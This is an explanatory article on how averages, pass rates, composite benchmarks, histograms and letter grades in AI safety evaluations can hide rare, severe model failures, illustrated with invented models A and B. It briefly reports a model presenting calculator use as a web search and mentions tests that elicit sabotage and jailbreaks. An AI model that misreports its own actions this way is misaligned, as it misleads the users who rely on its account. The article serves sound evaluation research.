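# Summarising distributions of AI model scores and outputs without losing tail risks

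## Score distributions and their tails

Developers and outside evaluators test a language model by sending it a large number of prompts and grading the responses. A safety test can easily produce thousands of responses, each scored for how harmful or otherwise unwanted it is. The score distribution shows how many responses received each score. Almost everyone who has to decide on a model's release looks instead at a summary of the distribution, such as an average, a chart or a letter grade.

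Summaries work well when the typical response matters most, but in safety testing the most important responses are often the rarest. One working recipe for a nerve agent does more damage than a thousand slightly rude replies, and it may appear only once in a hundred thousand responses. Such rare, severe responses form the tail, or thin end, of the distribution, and even an accurate summary can leave them out.

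### From prompts to scores

The choice of prompts determines what a test score measures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so the test score estimates the score on that population. The population differs greatly between tests. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly at random from real ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Their failure rates, given per 100,000, describe something close to ordinary use. The tool in *Bloom*, by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), instead uses a language model to write scenarios meant to bring out one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage. A high failure rate there reflects how provocative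 the scenarios are as well as how the model behaves.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, build their prompts from random numbers, using a second model's vocabulary. This gives them an explicit probability distribution over prompts, which real traffic lacks. However, nobody types such prompts, and the researchers warn against reading their probabilities as estimates of what happens in deployment.

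The model then responds by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, so a given prompt in principle yields the same response every time. Above zero it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that most safety benchmarks run each prompt once, often at temperature zero.

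Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers, and his reason applies directly to tails. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 70% of the time at temperature one, it answers correctly every time at temperature zero, because it always picks the more likely answer. A failure that occurs once in a thousand responses disappears in the same way. The effect is less exact for long responses, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, not the most likely whole response, but a test at temperature zero still records only one response per prompt and misses the others that users would get.

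The judge comes last, and may be a person, a classifier or another language model with grading instructions. It assigns each response a severity score, a number that is higher when the response is worse. Scales differ between tests. Gupta and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10, while the judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Eshra and colleagues study models that produce far too much text, so one of their measures uses the number of tokens as the severity score.

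A judge model can also give the same transcript different scores on repeated runs. When Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably, and varied more on transcripts with higher average scores. This makes the tail harder to measure with GPT-5, because more severe responses get noisier scores.

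### Thresholds and probabilities

To talk about the tail with any precision, an evaluator has to fix a threshold: a severity score at or above which a response counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues set it at 7 out of 10, Angell and colleagues at 0.75. The exceedance probability is then the probability that a response scores at or above the threshold. Eshra and colleagues write the threshold as τ, and in that notation

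exceedance probability at τ = P(severity score ≥ τ).

Raising the threshold τ never increases the probability that a score exceeds it. The tail has no natural starting point, so the evaluator sets τ by making a judgement about harm before computing any statistics.

The exceedance probability covers the whole mixture of prompts. The per-prompt failure probability is the probability that a single sampled response to one fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. Broadwater writes it as a function of model, prompt and temperature, any of which can change its value. If failure means reaching the threshold, the exceedance probability is the average of the per-prompt failure probability over the prompt distribution.

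### Two sources of variation

Scores differ for two reasons. Some prompts draw worse responses than others, and one prompt draws different responses on different tries. A standard result, the law of total variance, says that the two contributions add up:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance among repeated responses to one prompt.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Miller applied the formula to language-model tests, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts across many benchmarks.

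The split matters because very different models can produce the same failure rate. Imagine two models that each fail on 1% of responses. The first has a failure probability of 1% on every prompt. The second fails every time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Ask each of them 1,000 prompts once, and both will show about ten failures. For failures scored as yes or no, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the variance of a prompt's observed failure rate after K responses as

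Var(p) + (1/K) × average of p(1 − p),

where p is the per-prompt failure probability. With one response per prompt, this comes to 0.0099 for both imaginary models, so they look identical. With eight responses per prompt, the number used in that paper's own test of 200 prompts, the first model's figure falls to about 0.0012 and the second's stays at 0.0099. Only repetition tells them apart. The difference has practical consequences, as a developer can find and fix a few bad prompts far more easily than a small risk spread over everything.

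Lowering the temperature mostly moves this variation rather than removing it. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero removes all the variance among repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt either always fails or never does, and their tail comes entirely from differences between prompts.

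Whether repeated sampling or the choice of questions contributes more variance depends on what is measured. Wang found that repeated sampling usually contributed more, but he compared pairs of models on the same capability questions, which cancels much of the effect of question difficulty common to both models. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between about 11% and 34% of the variance to repeated sampling from one model. Neither result concerns harmful responses. Gupta and colleagues came closer to that subject when they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with high or low average scores gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied between runs.

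A prompt with consistently low scores can still produce harmful responses. The variance term p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends, so a prompt that fails once in a thousand tries has very little variance. Five responses to it will contain no failures 99.5% of the time. Angell and colleagues found harmful responses that surfaced only after thousands of tries at the same query.

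A larger sample reduces random error but not the error from fixed choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats components such as the sample of test items and the repeats as random, and choices such as temperature and scoring method as fixed. Williams and colleagues found a fixed error in their predictions of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the replay environment and the live product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

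### Rare failures at scale

The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of queries. If the probability is one in a million, a model that gets a million queries a day will fail once a day on average, and one that gets a billion will fail a thousand times.

If failures are independent and each query fails with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million averages one failure a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. (Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote and round this chance to 1, which is the expected number of failures.) More than a third of days therefore pass without a failure, while the chance of a whole week without one is less than one in a thousand.

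This result depends partly on responses being independent. Broadwater cautions that responses from a live system may be correlated, for instance because of shared server conditions. Many users may also send the same bad prompt on the same day. The average would still be one failure a day, but the failures would arrive in clumps. When failure probabilities differ between prompts, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying together the queries' chances of passing safely and subtracting the product from one. They use this formula to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

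Jones and colleagues write that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A model that fails once in a million responses would fail about a thousand times a day at a billion responses a day, but a test of 10,000 responses would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one failure. Whether a thousand failures a day is tolerable depends on what they are, so summaries have to report severity along with frequency.

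### Models A and B

The following example uses invented scores for two fictional models, A and B, to compare different summaries of the same data. Each model has produced 10,000 responses, and a judge has scored each response from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the worst the scale allows).

| Severity score | Model A: responses | Model B: responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,045 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,450 |
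| 20 | 450 | 450 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The two columns are nearly the same. B has 45 more harmless responses than A and 50 fewer at a score of 10, so its everyday behaviour looks slightly better. But B also has five responses at 100, where A has none. Those five are obvious in the table, and someone who reads only a summary should also learn about them.

Even the table omits which prompt each response belongs to. B's five worst responses might all come from one prompt that B handles badly, or from five unrelated prompts that it nearly always handles well.

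### Two ways to lose a tail

A summary can lose the tail by discarding extreme scores in the sample, even before anyone computes a headline figure. Inspect is a widely available testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When a test asks each prompt several times, Inspect by default first averages the repeated scores into one score per prompt, according to *Scoring Metrics*, part of UK AISI's documentation. Suppose a prompt gets nine responses at 0 and one at 100. Its average is 10, the same as for a prompt with ten mildly bad responses scored 10 each. Inspect can instead take the median or the most common score, which are both 0 here, or the maximum, which preserves the 100 but hides the nine harmless responses. The lost detail can be recovered if somebody has kept the individual scores.

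A tail can also be missing because the sample contains no cases from it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a companion post to the paper by Williams and colleagues, notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance is a little under 10%. The post puts the method's lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages, even though the project analysed some 1.3 million conversations. A smaller test of Model B would have the same problem. If B's true rate of responses scoring 100 is 5 in 10,000, an evaluator who stops after 1,000 responses has about a 61% chance of seeing none of them, and will then have no sign that B can produce anything worse than A.

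A's empty cell shows only that A produced no 100 in these 10,000 responses, and it may still produce one. Rechecking the stored scores can't settle this, because they cover only those responses. The evaluator can instead calculate how high the failure probability could still be, search for failures with a different sampling method, or extrapolate from the observed scores.

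## Averages, pass rates and composite scores

To get a mean severity score, an evaluator adds up all the scores and divides by the number of responses. Models A and B both total 26,000 points over 10,000 responses, so both have a mean of 2.60. B's five responses at 100 add 500 points, but B also has 50 fewer responses at 10, which takes the same 500 points away. Other common summaries of the two models come out almost as close:

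| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Standard deviation | 5.85 | 6.22 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| Pass rate, failure threshold 10 | 80.00% | 80.45% |
| Pass rate, failure threshold 40 | 99.50% | 99.45% |
| Pass rate, failure threshold 100 | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Mean without the top and bottom 5% | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Mean of the middle half | 0 | 0 |

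### Spread and error bars

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it in the same units as the scores. Squaring gives extra weight to scores far from the mean, so B's standard deviation is about 6% larger than A's. But we can't tell from the standard deviation where the extra spread comes from. If we replace B's five responses at 100, and 75 of those at 20, with 50 responses at 40 and 30 at 0, the mean and standard deviation stay exactly the same, but the worst score drops from 100 to 40.

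The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of responses. If the responses are independent, it estimates how far the sample mean typically falls from the true mean. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean, from 2.49 to 2.71 for A and from 2.48 to 2.72 for B.

These intervals are narrow, but they only concern the mean. With four times as many responses they would be half as wide, and about five in every 10,000 of B's responses would still score 100.

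The interval around a mean can be narrower, and so look more precise, because the sample missed the tail. A sample of 1,000 responses from B with no score of 100 will typically have a mean near 2.55 and a margin of error of 0.36. With one score of 100, the mean rises to about 2.65 and the margin to 0.41. Both intervals contain the true mean, but bounding how often rare failures occur requires a separate calculation.

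### Pass rates and trimmed means

The pass rate is the share of responses that score below the failure threshold, or one minus the sample's exceedance probability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use such yes-or-no proportions as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

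A pass rate treats all failures alike. With the threshold at 40, B's five responses at 100 count the same as its fifty at 40, and its pass rate is 0.05 percentage points below A's. The standard error of each rate is about 0.07 points, so this difference is too small to distinguish the models. With the threshold at 10, B looks better than A. Only a threshold above 40 isolates the five worst responses, and even then rounding 99.95% to 100% hides the difference.

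A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. Statisticians use it when extreme values are likely to be mistakes, such as readings from a faulty sensor. Safety evaluators could use it for a similar reason, since a judge model may sometimes give a harmless response a score of 100. But trimming also removes real scores of 100. Dropping 0.05% of responses from each end removes all five of B's scores of 100, after which B's mean is 2.55 and A's is 2.58. Trimming a quarter from each end leaves only zeros for both models.

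If the concern is judge error, a person can read five suspicious transcripts in a few minutes. The opposite of trimming is to average only the worst share of responses, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### Averaging across benchmarks

Evaluators often average again, across several tests, to get one composite score per model. One example is *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a suite of five tests from Stanford University. For four of the tests, two judge models grade each response and HELM averages their grades. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias, which HELM grades by exact match with the right answer. The composite is the unweighted mean of the five test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer (the reverse of a severity score).

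In figures that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved in November 2025, xAI's Grok-4 averages 0.84. Its five parts reproduce that figure:

(0.40 + 0.92 + 0.94 + 0.96 + 0.97) / 5 = 0.838.

The 0.40 is Grok-4's score on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses requests for help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons. Each part counts for a fifth, so Grok-4 would still have averaged 0.76 if it had scored zero on HarmBench.

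This weakness showed up even without sophisticated attacks. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM version sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests. When Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models requests altered by one such automated method, scores fell by 25.9% on average.

HELM's average gives its five benchmarks equal weight, a choice that affects the score. HELM's version of HarmBench has 400 items, and the lab's other pages list 100 for SimpleSafetyTests, 450 for XSTest, 995 for Anthropic Red Team and 999 for BBQ. One SimpleSafetyTests item therefore counts about ten times as much as one BBQ item. Weighting every item equally would raise Grok-4's average to 0.88, although these item counts come from a slightly later release than its scores.

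The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer figures, retrieved on May 31, 2026. They include Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, the last from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Part | Grok-4 (Nov 2025) | Grok 4.3 (May 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM 5.1 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
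| BBQ | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Published average | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Between the two Grok versions, the HarmBench score more than doubled, but the average rose by only 0.03 because the BBQ score fell sharply. A reader who saw only the averages would miss both changes. DeepSeek and GLM have almost the same average, although DeepSeek is weakest on social bias and GLM on XSTest. XSTest combines two opposite errors, refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous and complying with harmful ones, so GLM's score of 0.46 doesn't show which error the model makes.

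The same index gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87 and a BBQ score of 0.00. The mean of its five listed scores is 0.70, but the mean without BBQ is 0.87. The zero is probably a technical failure, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 on BBQ in November, but someone who saw only the average wouldn't know that a score was missing from it.

The choice of tests can matter more than any weighting. HELM AIR, another Stanford benchmark, measures how often models refuse requests across 314 categories of risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) took scores from HELM AIR and HELM Safety on the same day in November, and Grok-4's average on HELM AIR was 0.40, less than half its HELM Safety average. In the May 2026 figures, GLM 5.1 ranks first of eight models on HELM AIR and sixth on HELM Safety.

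An average of a judge model's grades can omit some responses, and if the judge often refuses to grade harmful text, the worst responses are the most likely to be missing. Kaiyom and colleagues found this pattern of refusals when they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. It returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of HarmBench responses from DBRX, one of the weakest models in their study. They chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges instead, which graded at least 99.8% of the same responses.

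A high composite score can hide a rare failure. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. Completely failing one of the 100 items in its SimpleSafetyTests component lowers the composite by 0.002, a difference often lost in rounding. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in that test except one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that even the top-scoring models are very likely to behave unsafely in some cases.

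### Weak subgroups in a pooled score

Pooling different kinds of prompts into one average has a similar effect. Suppose that 100 of Model B's 10,000 prompts were in one language, and that all five responses that scored 100 came from those prompts. B's rate of such responses would be 5% in that language and zero in every other, but the pooled rate would be 0.05%, a hundredth of the risk that speakers of that language would face.

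Models can score much lower in one form of a language than in another, at least in capability tests. Stanford HAI reports results for twelve models on a commonsense test in Slovenian with two possible answers per question. In the standard language, eleven of the twelve scored 82% or higher. In the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia, eight scored between 49% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If 5% of a test's questions were in the dialect, a model that scored 98% in standard Slovenian and 52% in the dialect would have a pooled score of 95.7%.

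The pooled score depends on the share of test prompts that come from each subgroup, which may differ from the share in real use. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied deployment risk once the calculation includes how common each kind of request is in practice.

Even if an evaluator gives twenty languages equal weight, a language the model handles badly counts for only a twentieth of the average. Reporting each language separately avoids this, but the results are noisier because each is based on fewer responses. For example, five failures in 100 responses give a failure rate of 5% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With many small subgroups, the worst result may be partly due to chance.

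### Probability times severity

A pass rate ignores severity, so an obvious remedy is to multiply the probability of a failure by how bad it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. A judge model checks each task for violations of set rules and rates each violation low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is then

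safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of tasks with a violation.

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. The weights make one high-severity violation equal to four low-severity ones, whether the high-severity violation is a moderately wrong refund or a deleted customer database.

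This happens because the product is the mean severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as zero. The same thing happens with models A and B if we count every nonzero score as a violation and divide scores by 100. A has violations in 20% of responses, with an average severity of 0.130, and B has them in 19.55%, with an average severity of 0.133. Both products are 0.026, so both models get a safety score of 0.974.

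Rabanser and colleagues also report the two factors separately, which does distinguish the agents with mild and grave violations. But average severity among violations can mislead too. Suppose an agent commits one grave violation in 100 tasks, and a new version commits the same grave violation plus three mild ones. The average severity falls from 1.0 to about 0.44, so the new version looks safer on that measure even though it committed three more violations. The combined safety score does get worse, from 0.99 to about 0.98. For a simulated customer-service test, the paper also plots the number of violations at each severity level, which keeps grave violations visible.

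The paper's overall reliability score averages measures of how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. The researchers leave safety out because they regard violations as "a *tail phenomenon*", and they treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

Their example supports this decision. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three qualities, averaging in safety with equal weight would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Leaving safety out prevents this, but the safety score is itself an average and still can't separate A from B.

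### When an average is the right summary

Averages are the right summary when harms add up. If an airline's agent makes many small refund errors, the expected total loss is the average loss per task times the number of tasks, and a rare large error matters only for what it adds to that total. Yu and colleagues calculate expected losses this way for a medium-sized online platform, combining benchmark failure rates with how common harmful requests are and how much incidents cost. Under typical assumptions about severity, they estimate an annual liability on the order of $10,000.

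By the same logic, A and B are equally harmful if a response scored 100 really does ten times the damage of one scored 10. Someone who thinks it does a thousand times the damage is objecting to the severity scale more than to the mean. Such disagreements are hard to settle because most severity scales lack a principled justification. Yu and colleagues found one in only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity.

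Averages also make models easy to compare if everyone runs the same tests. Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety partly because each developer was reporting results on its own selection of tests. They cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

On a scale with fixed limits, averages are stable even in small samples. A sample of 300 responses is enough to notice that a new version of Model B has doubled its mean severity, but it has only about a 14% chance of including a response with a severity of 100.

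That stability depends on the scale having a ceiling. If the judge gave B's five worst responses 10,000 points each instead of 100, B's mean would rise to 7.55 and exceed A's. But most samples of 1,000 responses would contain none of those five and have a mean near 2.55, while a sample with exactly one would have a mean of about 12.5. A scale that allows high enough scores for catastrophic harm makes the mean sensitive to the tail, but estimating the mean then requires a very large sample.

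## Histograms, rating scales and grades

A histogram keeps more of a score distribution than an average does, because it counts how many responses fall into each range of scores, but it doesn't show differences between responses in the same range. Judges' ratings and letter grades also group responses into ranges, often before anyone draws a chart.

### Building a histogram

To draw a histogram, an analyst picks a range of scores, divides it into bins, counts the responses in each bin, and draws a bar for each count. Any of these steps can change how the tail looks.

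Many plotting programs set a histogram's range from the lowest score in the data to the highest. That would be 0 to 40 for Model A and 0 to 100 for Model B, so ten equal bins would be 4 points wide for A and 10 for B, and the bars in the two charts would not be comparable. If the analyst fixes the range at 0 to 100 for both, ten bins of width 10 reproduce the table of scores exactly, because each distinct score gets its own bin.

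This depends on which bin includes a score that falls exactly on an edge. By the usual convention, it goes in the upper bin. Under the opposite convention, A's 1,500 responses at 10 would join the 8,000 at 0 in one bar of 9,500.

In the histogram, the bar at 100 for B's five worst responses is 0.06% as high as the tallest bar. If the tallest bar is 20 cm high, this one is about a tenth of a millimetre high, so the axis line will cover it. The right-hand side of the chart will look empty, and an analyst who wants a tidier chart may well crop that side out.

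Some analysts deliberately remove extreme values. *AILuminate* (2025), a paper on a safety benchmark of the same name, compares the lengths of the benchmark's test prompts with those in two other collections, in a chart that leaves out the other two collections' outliers. The paper uses a common definition of an outlier, which is any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (IQR) below the first quartile or above the third. These quartiles are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted data, and the IQR is the distance between them. Removing outliers does little harm in a chart of prompt lengths, but it would ruin a chart of severity scores. More than three quarters of A's and B's responses score 0, so both models have an IQR of 0, and the rule would remove every score above 0 and leave a single bar in each model's chart.

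A less drastic way to save space is to end with an open bin such as "40 and above". B's five responses at 100 then can't be distinguished from the others in that bin. The bin holds 55 of B's responses and 50 of A's, the same small gap as between their pass rates at a threshold of 40.

### Choosing the bin width

Statisticians have devised rules for choosing the width of the bins. A standard one, which David Freedman and Persi Diaconis published in 1981, is

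bin width = 2 × IQR / ∛n,

where n is the number of responses. The rule gives narrower bins when there are more data. For A and B it gives a width of zero, because their IQR is zero, so the analyst has to choose some other width.

The rule works on less lopsided data, but it still makes the tail hard to see. Suppose a third model has 10,000 responses and an IQR of 10 points. The cube root of 10,000 is about 21.5, so the bins are 0.93 points wide and 108 of them cover the scale. The middle half of the responses fills about eleven bins, with some 460 responses in each. If five severe responses are scattered between 60 and 100, they will probably fall into five different bins out of about 43, each with a bar one response high.

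The bin width depends only on the number of responses and the middle half of the scores. The scores of the five severe responses could all rise from 60 to 100 without changing the bin width.

This happens because the rule approximates the width that minimises the total squared difference between the histogram and the true distribution, and squaring makes errors in small bars add almost nothing to the total. Leaving out B's five worst responses is an error of 0.05 percentage points in one bar. Misstating the tallest bar by one percentage point adds 400 times as much. This weighting is sensible for someone who wants to know the general shape of the data.

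### Making the tail visible

The quickest fix is to plot the counts on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the count by ten. If the axis starts at 1, B's bar at 100 is 18% as tall as the tallest bar, which makes it easy to see.

The main drawback of a logarithmic count axis is that readers can no longer compare counts by eye. A's bar for 1,500 responses at 10 is about four fifths as high as its bar for 8,000 responses at 0. The starting point of the axis is also arbitrary, and it affects the smallest counts most. A bin with one response has no height on an axis that starts at 1, so the analyst has to start lower to show it. Starting at 0.1 makes that bar visible but also raises B's bar at 100 from 18% to 35% of the tallest bar's height.

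An exceedance plot avoids bins altogether. For each score on the horizontal axis, it shows the share of responses with that score or a higher one, which is the sample's exceedance probability. To draw it, the analyst sorts the responses from worst to mildest and counts down the list. These are the values for A and B:

| Severity score | Model A: share at or above | Model B: share at or above |
|---|---|---|
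| 10 | 20.00% | 19.55% |
| 20 | 5.00% | 5.05% |
| 40 | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05% |

With a logarithmic vertical axis, the two curves almost coincide up to 40, where A's curve ends and B's drops to 0.05% and stays flat to 100. The plot also shows the failure rate at every threshold, so a reader who thinks the evaluator's threshold is too low can read off the rate at a higher one.

Exceedance plots are less familiar than histograms and easier to misread. To find how many responses scored exactly 20, the reader has to subtract one height from another. Because each point includes everything to its right, one extra response at 100 raises the whole curve, although only the right-hand end moves visibly. That end is also the least certain. B's value at 100 comes from five responses, so its standard error is almost half the value. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so A's curve stops, which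 a reader could mistake for a limit on what A can do.

If the audience expects a histogram, the analyst can use finer bins at the severe end, for instance 20 points wide in the middle of the scale and 5 points wide above 80. When bins differ in width, the height of each bar should be the count divided by the width, or wide bins will look too full. B's bar at 100 then has a height of one response per point of score, compared with 804.5 for its zeros if their bin is 10 points wide. Even with finer bins, the analyst therefore still needs a logarithmic axis or a table.

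Finer bins are also useful only if the judge can tell neighbouring scores apart. If the judge is as inconsistent on severe transcripts as GPT-5 was in the test by Gupta and colleagues, it is partly luck whether a response lands in the 90–95 bin or the 95–100 bin. The evaluator should also fix the bin edges before seeing the results, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can merge an inconveniently severe group of responses with a larger, milder one.

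The top bin should never be open-ended, and its label should give the range of scores that actually occurred. Labels of "40 to 40" for A and "40 to 100" for B would show the difference between them. Labelling both bins "40 to 100" because the scale ends at 100 would hide that difference just as well as "40 and above". Where severity has no maximum, as when Eshra and colleagues count the tokens in a runaway response, the only accurate upper edge is the highest observed score. That score will usually grow with the sample, so it describes the sample and is weak evidence of the model's limit.

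### Judges with few levels

A chart can't show a distinction that the judge didn't record. Angell and colleagues use the five-level judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. They reduce the five levels to two bins with a threshold of 0.75, and all the probabilities they then estimate are of landing in the upper bin.

A five-level scale can preserve the tail, depending mostly on where the boundaries between levels lie. If we divide the scores of A and B by 100 and round them to the nearest level, the 40s become 0.5 and the 100s become 1.0. With the threshold at 0.75, A has no harmful responses and B has five, which is a clearer result than most of the histograms above would give. If the judge's top level instead began at the equivalent of 40, it would contain 50 of A's responses and 55 of B's.

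However, even a well-placed top level does not distinguish between the outputs in it. One StrongREJECT request is for instructions on writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. A complete answer to it has the same maximum score, 1.0, as a complete answer to a request for help with building a bomb.

Bloom, the tool by Gupta and colleagues, also reduces its ten levels to two bins. Its headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. If ten of a hundred transcripts reach that threshold, the rate is 10% whether those ten all score 7 or all score 10. If they all scored 6, the rate would be zero. A one-point variation in the judge's scores on borderline transcripts can therefore change the rate a lot, even though it hardly changes the average score. Publishing the number of transcripts at each of the ten levels would take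 one line and solve most of this.

A chart with equally spaced bars also makes it look as if each step up in level adds the same amount of harm, which may not be true. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers say whether the levels are equal steps, grow like a power law, or mark the point where harm becomes catastrophic. They cite the scales that doctors use for injuries and security engineers use for software vulnerabilities as examples to follow.

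Many judges have only two levels from the start, and their designers choose where to draw the line between them. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) compared five candidate judges for a test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They used 921 items with known answers, which they had altered with the same attack techniques as the test. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% of acceptable responses but missed 84.8% of violating ones.

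Either kind of error can hide a small tail. Suppose only B's five responses at 100 are real violations and the judge's errors are independent. The second judge would have about a 44% chance of passing all five as acceptable. The first would probably catch at least four, but it would also flag nearly 3,000 harmless responses, and someone would have to read every flagged response to find the real violations. Goel and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed violations, which is the right preference if the tail matters and someone has the time to check the alarms.

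### Scores that crowd below a ceiling

A classifier that returns a decimal between 0 and 1 can have a similar problem to a scale with few levels. Many such classifiers first compute an unbounded score, called a logit, and then squeeze it into that interval, so very different logits can end up just below 1. For example, logits of 4.6 and 6.9 become 0.99 and 0.999, which almost any histogram will put in the same bin.

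*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found this crowding in scores from Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Zhou gave 30,000 prompts to each of four models and scored one completion per prompt. Among the top 1% of scores for Mistral-Nemo, which is about 300 completions, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95. About 27 of the texts rated most toxic therefore scored between 0.95 and 1, too close together to rank by eye. The ceiling at 1 can also mislead anyone who fits a curve to the tail.

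Zhou's remedy was to convert the scores s back to logits with the formula

logit = log(s / (1 − s)),

which spreads the crowded scores out again. This costs nothing to compute, but it requires scores stored with enough decimal places. If the software has rounded a score to 1, the formula divides by zero and the original logit is gone. The spread-out scores also need careful reading, because a higher logit means that the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic. A plain insult may get a higher logit than a subtle threat, and no transformation will put the two in order of harm.

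### Grades

A letter grade usually results from several such reductions. The AILuminate benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat models for twelve kinds of hazard, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. A group of language models labels each response as violating or not, and the percentage of violating responses determines which of five grades the chat model gets.

Only the top grade has a fixed boundary. To be Excellent, a system must have at most 0.1% violating responses, or 10 per 10,000. The other grades compare the system's percentage with that of a reference system. MLCommons still described the same scale in 2026. For individual hazards, MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives the resulting cut-offs as percentages, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does the same for the jailbreak test as a whole.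 Converted to violations per 10,000 responses, the upper limits of the grades are:

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference system | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed at 0.1%) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 times | 560 | 1,220 | 770 |
| Good | up to 1.5 times | 1,670 | 3,660 | 2,310 |
| Fair | up to 3 times | 3,330 | 7,320 | 4,630 |
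| Poor | 3 times or more | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

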